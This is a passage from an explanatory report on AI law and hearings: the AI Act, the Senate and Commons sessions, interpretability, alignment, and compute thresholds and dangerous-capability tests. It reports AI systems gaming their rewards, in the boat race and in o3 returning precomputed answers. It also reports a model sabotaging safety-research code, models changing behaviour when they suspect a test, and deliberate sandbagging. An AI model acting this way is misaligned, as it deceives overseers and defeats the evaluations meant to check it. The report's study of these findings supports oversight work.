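| Open code | Regulators can demand source code if other checks are not enough (AI Act, Article 74) | Nothing |
| A reason for the decision | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, if she asks for one |
| Understanding of internal workings | None; the bank need only be able to interpret the output (AI Act, Article 13) | Nothing |
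| Notice of a machine | The bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her (AI Act, Article 26) | A statement that the bank used AI |

Article 50 adds a duty for chatbots of the kind Mason described. Suppliers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Articles 13 and 26 do not apply to systems like the bank's until December 2027. It is uncertain whether Article 86 can operate before then, because it depends on the Act's rules about which systems are high-risk. Data Protection Report notes that the first question a national court sent to the Court of Justice about the AI Act already concerned a right to an explanation.

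### What interpretability research can deliver

The Commons committee's final report quoted an expert paper for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which found that researchers could not yet explain in understandable terms how general-purpose models reach their outputs. They have since made partial progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of components estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

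This is a warning for any law that relies on a system to explain itself. The model clearly described a correct way to add, which might well have passed as a "satisfactory" explanation, but it had done the sum differently. A bank that asked a language model to assess a loan and then justify the decision could receive an equally plausible and inaccurate answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the steps in a simplified copy of the model, which may leave out things the original does. As of December 2026, nobody has published a method that fully explains how a leading model reaches its answers.

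Partial interpretability methods can still help an investigator, but they are better at revealing a fault than at confirming that there is none. If researchers found a component in the bank's network that responds to postcodes, and changing it altered the score, that would be strong evidence that the network was using postcodes. If they found no such component, they could not conclude that postcodes played no part, because the network might spread the information across many components that their tools had missed.

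None of the laws discussed here requires developers to understand a model's internal workings. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with what companies disclose about their safety practices. The European Parliament came closest in June 2023, when it proposed that suppliers of high-risk systems use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make their systems' output interpretable. Negotiators left this out of the final Article 13 of the AI Act. The duty would have become stricter as research improved. Under the final text, a supplier can ignore a new interpretability method as long as the organisation using the system can interpret its output.

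## Alignment and badly specified goals

AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A developer who understood every step of a model's workings would still have to solve this problem. Designers cannot give a computer their intentions directly, so they train the system on something measurable, such as a score, a set of approved examples or ratings from human judges.

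Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated goal in a way that defeats the intended one. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. Both men later testified to Congress.

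A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the program tended to run past it to the end, because going right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin.

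The two faults can be distinguished by the score. The boat scored well while doing something nobody wanted, so the scoring was wrong. The coin program scored badly once the coin moved, even though its reward formula contained no mistake. A law requiring developers to publish their goals might therefore expose the boat's problem, but not the coin program's.

### "Concrete Problems" in the 2016 report

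"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Amodei and five colleagues, uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, including reward hacking. The Science and Technology Committee cited the paper in October 2016, in the same paragraph as DeepMind's "kill switch". The committee wrote only that the researchers had examined "potential AI safety challenges" and considered how to make systems safe and reliable. It named none of the five problems in that paragraph, and it mentioned two of them elsewhere in its report without linking them to the paper.

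| Problem | The cleaning robot | In the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Not in the section on safety |
| Reward hacking | Earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera | Not in the section on safety |
| Oversight that people can afford | Must learn what to throw away although its owner can check only a few items | Not in the section on safety |
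| Safe exploration | Experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Named in the annex on the visit to DeepMind |
| Distribution shift | Uses habits from an office on a factory floor | Treated as bias: a system trained mostly on white faces recognises others less well |

The committee wrote that AI should operate "as intended", which is the aim of alignment, but it put this under verification and validation. Validation could in principle catch a badly chosen goal, though the committee's examples all concern systems that fail or change over time, not systems that succeed at the wrong thing, as the boat program did.

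A footnote in the report cites an Economist article called "Frankenstein's paperclips". The title alludes to a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. The committee cited the article as a source on a photo app that had mislabelled black people.

### The dog in the Seine

On 25 January 2023, Dawn Butler asked Michael Osborne at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about the different types of bias in machine learning. He began with biased data, but then said that clean data would not be enough, because AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". He told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a piece of steak after rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog then seemed to be saving a child every other day, until an investigation found that it was pushing them in.

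The Parisians wanted fewer children in the river, but they rewarded the dog for each rescue. If one child a month fell in by accident and the dog pushed in another 15, it would get 16 steaks instead of one.

Repairing the reward is hard. Giving the dog a steak for each day no child entered the water would stop it from pushing children in, but once a child had fallen in, the dog would have no reason to rescue them. A programmer could give a machine one point for each rescue and deduct two for each fall. The machine would then lose a point by pushing a child in and rescuing them. If a child slipped, it would end at −1 if it rescued the child and −2 if it didn't. This works only if someone sees every fall, and it gives the machine a reason to hide falls.

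The dog analogy fits systems trained by reward better than systems that follow written instructions, since the dog in Paris was given no instructions. It also understates the problem of scale, because software can repeat a trick thousands of times before anyone looks, whereas the dog pushed children into the water one at a time, in public. Nor does the analogy explain the coin program, which learned the wrong goal from a sound reward.

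Butler replied "Absolutely" and said this was why AI made her nervous. She then asked how to stop people putting all their confidence in AI. Her worry was sensible, but her question did not address who should check the goals.

### The dog, the bear and the treats

Tracey Crouch later asked Michael Cohen what risks AI posed to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. He said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", and explained why with another analogy about a dog. A dog in training earns treats by doing what its owner likes, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. A bear that met a trainer carrying a bag of treats in the woods would probably take them by force.

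A better rule about steak might have reformed the Seine dog, because it still had to rescue children to earn its steak, but no rule about when to hand out treats will restrain the bear. The analogy also shows why good behaviour in training can be weak evidence, because an animal that cannot reach the treats has to please the trainer, whatever it would do if it could reach them.

AI models already exploit badly specified goals in mild ways. METR reported in June 2025 that, in one case, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program run faster and instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed.

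The bear analogy is less useful for predicting what a trained system will pursue. A bear likes food before anyone trains it, but an AI system starts with no such appetite, and training uses reward to adjust its weights. The trained system may seek reward, or it may seek something that merely accompanied reward, as the coin program did. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people too readily assume the system will seek reward itself.

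Cohen's argument concerns a system that plans how to get as much reward as possible. He, Osborne and Marcus Hutter had set out the argument's assumptions in a paper the year before, so when Osborne told the committee that he endorsed everything Cohen had said, he was not giving an independent opinion.

### Regulating planners instead of "AI"

Crouch asked how anyone could design regulation without an agreed definition of AI. Cohen answered that "AI is the wrong concept" and proposed rules only for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

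Each part of that phrase excludes something. A bank's credit network predicts whether customers will repay but takes no action to make them do so. Deep Blue planned its chess moves, but its engineers had given it the rules, so it did not have to learn how its world worked. A system that learned how a company's customers behave, and then planned a year of actions to raise revenue, would be covered. Cohen wanted to leave out systems that imitate people, which he thought no more likely to take over the world than the people they copied. (The transcript has him saying this backwards, as humans imitating AI, and nobody queried it.)

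Cohen's category has the advantage of excluding most useful software. Its weakness is the line between predicting and planning. Two months after the hearing, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which runs a text-predicting model in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. In July 2023, Amodei told senators that such systems were not yet very effective but might be "a taste of the future". Developers have since used rewards to train language models directly on long tasks. The definition would have excluded most commercial chatbots in January 2023 but could now cover many leading products, which makes it more relevant and much more expensive to apply.

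Osborne had begun the session by recommending that governments consider each application of AI on its merits, which differs from regulating a class of algorithms. No member asked how his advice fitted with Cohen's, and Crouch moved on to black boxes. In April 2024 Cohen developed the proposal in the journal *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two legal scholars. They argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Legislators have not adopted this category of agent, and the AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all single out the most powerful models largely by the computing power used to train them.

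### Senator Coons and national values

Senators were more interested in which values AI should have. According to the U.S. Senate transcript for 16 May 2023, Chris Coons asked Sam Altman whether constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them, would work better than training a model to avoid every kind of harmful content. It was a good technical question, since a principle might extend to new cases that a list of bad examples leaves out. Altman said it was extremely important to give models values, by whatever method, but he did not say which method worked better.

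Coons then told Christina Montgomery of IBM that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the Communist Party's values. He was concerned about how to promote AI that "reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) classes this remark as "AI nationalism". Which political values an AI should promote is a different question from whether it is aligned with its developer's intentions. A Chinese model that reliably promoted the party's values would be aligned in this sense, while an American model meant to strengthen democracy would be misaligned if it learned to flatter voters instead.

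Mazie Hirono came closer to the technical problem when she asked what GPT-4 treated as a harmful request. Altman mentioned violence, self-harm and adult content, and said OpenAI refused all adult content because it could not reliably separate the harmful part. Hirono asked whether a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest would count. Gary Marcus told her she had found the central scientific issue. He said no existing method could give a machine a complete grasp of what counts as harm, so developers compare new cases with examples that people have labelled. Hirono was short of time and went back to licensing.

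### The July 2023 hearing

Ten weeks later, Bengio told the same subcommittee that governments could act on four things: access to powerful AI systems, the systems' alignment, their raw intellectual power and the scope of their actions (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He defined alignment as ensuring that systems "act as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". These requirements can conflict, because a model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters does what its user intends but violates those norms.

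In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell wrote that his research concerned how to keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than people. In his spoken testimony, he described systems pursuing "mis-specified" objectives as the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. An article by the Future of Life Institute had already linked the story to his work on "value alignment". As a modern example, he cited social media algorithms that companies had trained to maximise clicks and that had learned to manipulate users. He said of language models that "we don't even know what their objectives are", because they imitate people and probably absorb human goals in training.

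In his opening statement, Amodei warned that AI could help people make biological weapons and recommended, among other things, safety tests for new models. Under questioning, he explained that Anthropic trains its model in a loop, checking whether the model's responses follow written principles. He said repeatedly that the method was imperfect.

No senator used "alignment" as a technical term in the full transcript published by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. Josh Hawley came closest to the word when he imagined generative AI "aligned and integrated and folded into search", meaning Anthropic's technology combined with Google's. Nobody asked Bengio how a regulator could tell whether a system was aligned. Richard Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and scams, and Marsha Blackburn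 asked about privacy and musicians' earnings.

Hawley nevertheless found a real gap in the witnesses' testimony, which was that aligning a system with a company's intentions does not protect the public. A system perfectly aligned with an advertiser, for example, might use any means available to hold people's attention. Hawley asked Amodei whether Anthropic told its model not to help massive companies make a profit. Amodei described the training method, and Hawley replied that what is ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology.

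Blackburn said that nobody had intended social media to harm children, and that people had used the technology in ways nobody foresaw. Russell instead said that the algorithms had pursued the goal their makers gave them. Nobody at the hearing discussed this difference, although Blackburn's explanation would call for restricting what people do with the technology and Russell's would call for changing the goal.

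By the end of 2023, the word "alignment" had appeared in the title of a Senate event. On 6 December the Senate's leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, reports telling participants that regulators could not rely on the playbook of the past fifty years (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Russell also sent a statement, which drew partly on his July testimony (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). The forum met in private, so no public transcript shows how senators responded.

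### Recital 110 of the AI Act

The EU mentioned alignment in the introduction to the AI Act. Recital 110, on the most capable general-purpose models, says that international approaches have identified risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those words also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. The phrase therefore probably came from diplomats rather than the European Parliament's hearing in March 2022.

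Recital 110 creates no duty, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1998 that a recital has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an article. Judges can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, and this one might help them do so. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines without mentioning alignment. A regulator could cite the recital to argue that misalignment is a systemic risk, but could not fine a developer merely for having a misaligned model.

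The word also appears in a binding part of the Act, Annex XI, which requires the same developers to describe, where applicable, how they have adapted their models, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This requires only documentation, so a developer whose alignment training had failed could comply by describing it accurately. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further by listing misalignment with human intent among the tendencies that developers should consider when assessing systemic risks.

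### Could alignment be a legal duty?

A legislature could write that developers "shall ensure that their models act in accordance with human intent". Supporters could point out that courts already apply equally broad standards. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody has had to turn "safety" into a formula. If a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program was failing, a judge can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of intention. The duty would also make the company that chose a bad goal pay for the resulting harm.

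Hawley's objection applies here because the clause does not specify whose intent counts. If the user's intent counts, the model must help a user who intends to commit fraud. If the developer's does, a company could escape liability by claiming afterwards that it had intended whatever the model did. A legislature could try to avoid this argument by requiring a minimum score, such as 95%, on an official alignment test. Developers would then train their models to pass the test, and the law itself would have set a badly specified goal.

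Research on how training generalises makes such a test look even less reliable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, which the original model never did. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

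Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, including trying to sabotage safety-research code in 12% of test runs. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. It would therefore have passed an official test consisting only of conversations. The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

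These experiments count against a duty to guarantee alignment, since a developer can cause broad misalignment by accident and fail to notice it. They give some support to a duty of care, because they show that a developer's training choices make a large difference. Such a duty might require a developer to state in advance how its model should behave, let outsiders test it on kinds of task absent from its training, and fix the problems they find. The written statement would counter the excuse that the company had intended the result, and unfamiliar tests would be harder to train for than a published one.

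Russell proposed to the senators a list of unacceptable behaviours, such as breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons, which would avoid the need to define alignment. Regulators would take any system that did one of these things off the market until its developer could show that it would never do so again. A court can establish whether a system broke into a computer far more easily than whether it shared its user's intentions, and the threat of a recall would give companies a strong reason to understand their own models. But the recall comes only after the harm, and a list would not have included the Seine dog's trick of pushing children into the river until somebody had seen the dog do it.

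## Dangerous-capability tests and computing-power thresholds

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon, if somebody wanted it to. Unlike Russell's proposed recall, it is meant to find danger before any harm is done. In 2023 Sam Altman proposed compulsory tests of this kind to US senators, and British officials explained voluntary ones to MPs. The laws that followed identify the most powerful models by a cruder measure, the number of calculations used to train them.

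### What a capability evaluation measures

Testers give a model a task that resembles the dangerous activity, along with the tools an attacker would have, and count how often it succeeds. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported testing a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

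An attacker using a model that succeeds three times in ten can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, though the owner of a real network might notice the early failures. But a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row in about one set of tests in twenty. It might also do better with clearer instructions or more time. A capability evaluation can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

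Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Decoder reported that the newest models had saturated AISI's cyber tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to measure their full ability.

Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. A model could behave perfectly in this test and still be able to hack into a bank's computers, which would matter a great deal if someone stole the model.

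Both kinds of test need a model that already exists, and good tests need scarce experts in subjects like virology and hacking. A legislature can't sensibly require these tests of every student who trains a small model. It has to say in advance who must test, based on something a developer knows before training begins.

### Estimating training compute

In AI, "compute" means the calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of training compute, from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, is 6 × the number of parameters (the model's weights) × the number of training tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per weight for each token. It does roughly two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

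Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training Meta's model took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

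A computing-power threshold such as 10^26 operations is convenient for a regulator. A developer can calculate whether a model will reach it before spending any money, and an inspector can check the calculation against records of how many chips ran and for how long. The threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small companies, because they can't afford nearly that much computing. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10^26 would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

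### Altman's licensing proposal

In his opening remarks on 16 May 2023, Altman suggested licensing and testing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). He became more specific after John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" that might kill everyone, and to each name two or three reforms in plain English.

In the U.S. Senate transcript, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent auditors would check the results. His example of a test was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying itself to an outside computer and continuing to run there.

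OpenAI had already tried this before it released GPT-4 that March, when it let the group now called METR test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The testers broke the task into steps, including getting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. They concluded that GPT-4 could not yet complete the whole task. Kennedy asked Altman to send him more information, and when he then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme, Altman said he loved his current job.

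Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what a law should cover. Altman said the "easiest" way to decide would be a threshold of computing power, though the figure would have to change, falling as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he called harder to define but more accurate. Asked for examples, he named a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create "novel biological agents". Legislators later adopted computing-power thresholds, whose main weakness is the one Altman described, that the figure has to be revised as algorithms improve.

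Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which is a good reason to doubt that this would be enough. But she also couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast field. Altman told her that he wanted licences for much more capable future systems, and that existing models didn't need them.

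Altman's support for prior approval did not last. He returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing that, according to Fortune (2025), focused on winning the AI race against China. When Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style system of approval before release, Altman said it would be disastrous.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a short outline for legislation in September 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces it as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The outline would require companies to register with an independent body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data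 governance and incident reporting.

The framework contained much of Altman's proposal, including the licence, the independent body and the audits, but its testing requirement was weaker. Altman had described tests that a model "has to pass", whereas the framework required developers only to have a testing programme, whatever the results. A company could meet this requirement even if its tests found that its model was good at designing viruses.

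The framework gave no capability threshold or compute figure. OpenAI could tell from the phrase "e.g., GPT-4" that it was covered, but a company with a slightly weaker model could not have known whether it was.

Blumenthal (2023) wrote in an email to supporters, *A new framework for regulating AI*, that the senators had produced the framework "in consultation with those leaders", meaning industry executives and experts. This account comes from one of the drafters, but it is promotional. Licensing was a senator's idea as well as a witness's. At the May hearing, Lindsey Graham had asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, comparing AI with nuclear power stations. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. Two years later, the two senators introduced a bill on testing that had no licensing requirement.

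### Pre-release testing in the Commons

On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (formerly the Science and Technology Committee) questioned Matt Clifford and Emran Mian, who had both worked on the summit. Clifford had been the Prime Minister's representative, and Mian was the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology.

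Clifford told the committee that more investment in a model reliably makes it more capable, but that not even its creators can say in advance what it will be able to do, "particularly in specific domains". Training compute is a large part of that investment, so a compute threshold can identify models that are likely to be powerful. It can't show which of them are good at a particular subject, such as chemistry.

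At the summit, nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford argued against leaving this testing to the companies because they don't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats and face commercial pressure to stop testing early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival in chatbots, but it had since gained some.

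Stephen Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn something dangerous from the government's tests. Clifford said that ChatGPT did not carry knowledge from one session to the next, but that customers could "fine-tune" a model by training it further on their own data, occasionally for harmful purposes. Governments should therefore test a model in every form the public will get, and fine-tune it themselves if the public will be able to. The companies had also agreed not to use the testers' questions in future models.

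This was one of the better technical exchanges in the hearings, because Metcalfe had spotted a real risk and the answer contained a principle that a drafter could have turned into a clause. Both men were thinking about information leaking to bad actors, and neither raised the possibility that a model might recognise a test and behave differently.

Dawn Butler established that the agreement was not binding. Clifford said the companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether more companies would join, Clifford said the agreement should include anyone working so close to the frontier that nobody could know a system's capabilities while it was in training. That is a sensible definition of who should be tested, but it sets no numerical threshold. Tracey Crouch asked why the King's Speech had not included the narrow AI bill her committee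 had recommended. Mian replied that the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

A voluntary agreement does not cover companies that never signed it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the Chinese model had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. CAISI published the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai had released the model's weights for anyone to download.

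### Five thresholds

The best-known American threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Probably no model had reached that level at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws continued to use the figure. The EU's lower threshold appeared in the deal that negotiators reached in closed meetings in December 2023. It had not been in the European Parliament's position of June 2023.

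| Text | Training compute | Further conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The developer can argue that its model is an exception | Must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
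| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Must publish safety information and report incidents |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | Must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Over 10^26 | None | Must take part in government testing before release |

None of the five uses dangerous abilities to decide which developers it covers. The AI Act comes closest, because it asks whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and training with 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. But the Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other, so it would still cover the best models if none were dangerous, and could miss a dangerous model that was only second-best. The 10^25 threshold has also become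 a worse indicator of these capabilities. A model trained with that many operations was among the best in the world in 2023, but would usually be far behind by the end of 2026.

Hawley and Blumenthal's eventual U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Experts as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" would attack the models, and developers would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. Developers who released a covered model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

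The bill is much tougher than the 2023 framework but, like the framework, it doesn't require a model to pass any test. A developer must take part in the programme, which would send it a report on the risks found, and the developer could then release the model. Altman's example appears only in a requirement that the Energy Secretary send Congress a plan within 360 days that discusses, among other things, "self-replication capabilities".

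California's SB 1047 kept more of the original idea of a threshold based on dangerous capabilities. It used computing power and cost to determine which developers it covered. Those developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. California later enacted SB 53 instead, which brings back the capability threshold but lets each of the largest developers set its own, provided they publish how they decide that a capability is dangerous.

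### Objections to counting compute

Algorithms improve, as Altman had warned, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. On that trend, an ability that took 10^26 operations in September 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The plausible range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, but even at the slowest rate a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

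DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Based on those 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model rivalled GPT-4o on many tests. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would raise the estimate to 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

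Developers can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best, as in the cyber-range example. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but not the compute used to run the finished model. S. 2938 doesn't count that either. Its definition of "computing power" mentions the resources used to "deploy, and run" models, but its threshold covers only the compute used for training.

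Specialised models are even harder to catch with computing-power thresholds. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses are harmless to people, but they are novel biological agents, and Altman had suggested the ability to create such agents as a threshold. By the same formula, the largest Evo model took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of the American threshold. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the five texts in the table copied it.

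Gavin Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is weaker against SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold, because a company that must publish its safety plans is less likely to make anyone think the danger is under control.

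The drafters knew the compute threshold would become outdated. The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but don't have to pass. It can also add a smaller model to the list because of its abilities or number of users. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, while SB 53 only asks California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. S. 2938 is the least flexible, because the Energy Secretary's new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution and it became law, which is as hard as amending the statute.

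Legislators have also tried two substantive fixes. As introduced, SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have handled the efficiency problem, but developers complained that they couldn't tell in advance whether they were covered. Legislators removed the provision and added the $100 million condition, which made the problem worse. If the price of a chip-hour in the earlier example fell from $2 to $1.40, the same training run would cost $97 million and the bill would no longer apply. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 included some cheaper models that learn by copying the outputs of a covered model, a process called distillation.

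The best defence of compute thresholds treats them only as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute should be used to select models for closer examination, not to settle how dangerous they are. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models does little damage, because later tests will clear them. The AI Act and S. 2938 both fit this description fairly well. But the filter's usefulness depends on the quality of those tests, and it misses dangerous models below the threshold.

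### When a model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of findings from its pre-release tests of AI models. In 96% of runs of one test, an alignment evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. This figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily decided that it is, or changed what it does. Anthropic checked the same model for a link to behaviour. It found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse.

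Other evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, but if they are right, a regulator whose tests were easy to recognise would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold.

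Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its results if the explanation was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. So a suspicious model may also look more dangerous than it is.

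All of these results concern how models choose to behave. Capability evaluations are harder to distort, because a model can't fake completing a cyber range, but it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 the testing group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that high scores would lead developers to remove the ability, and some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately got answers wrong. The 96% figure means that a model inclined to sandbag would seldom lack a cue to do so, and that high scores on a capability test now deserve more trust than low ones. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 sandbagged.

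This problem could affect much of what S. 2938 proposes. Its programme would estimate how likely a model is to cause various incidents, including deception of its operators, which depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The bill also calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible. It doesn't explain the phrase, but if it means tests that the model can't recognise as tests, they may be feasible less and less often.

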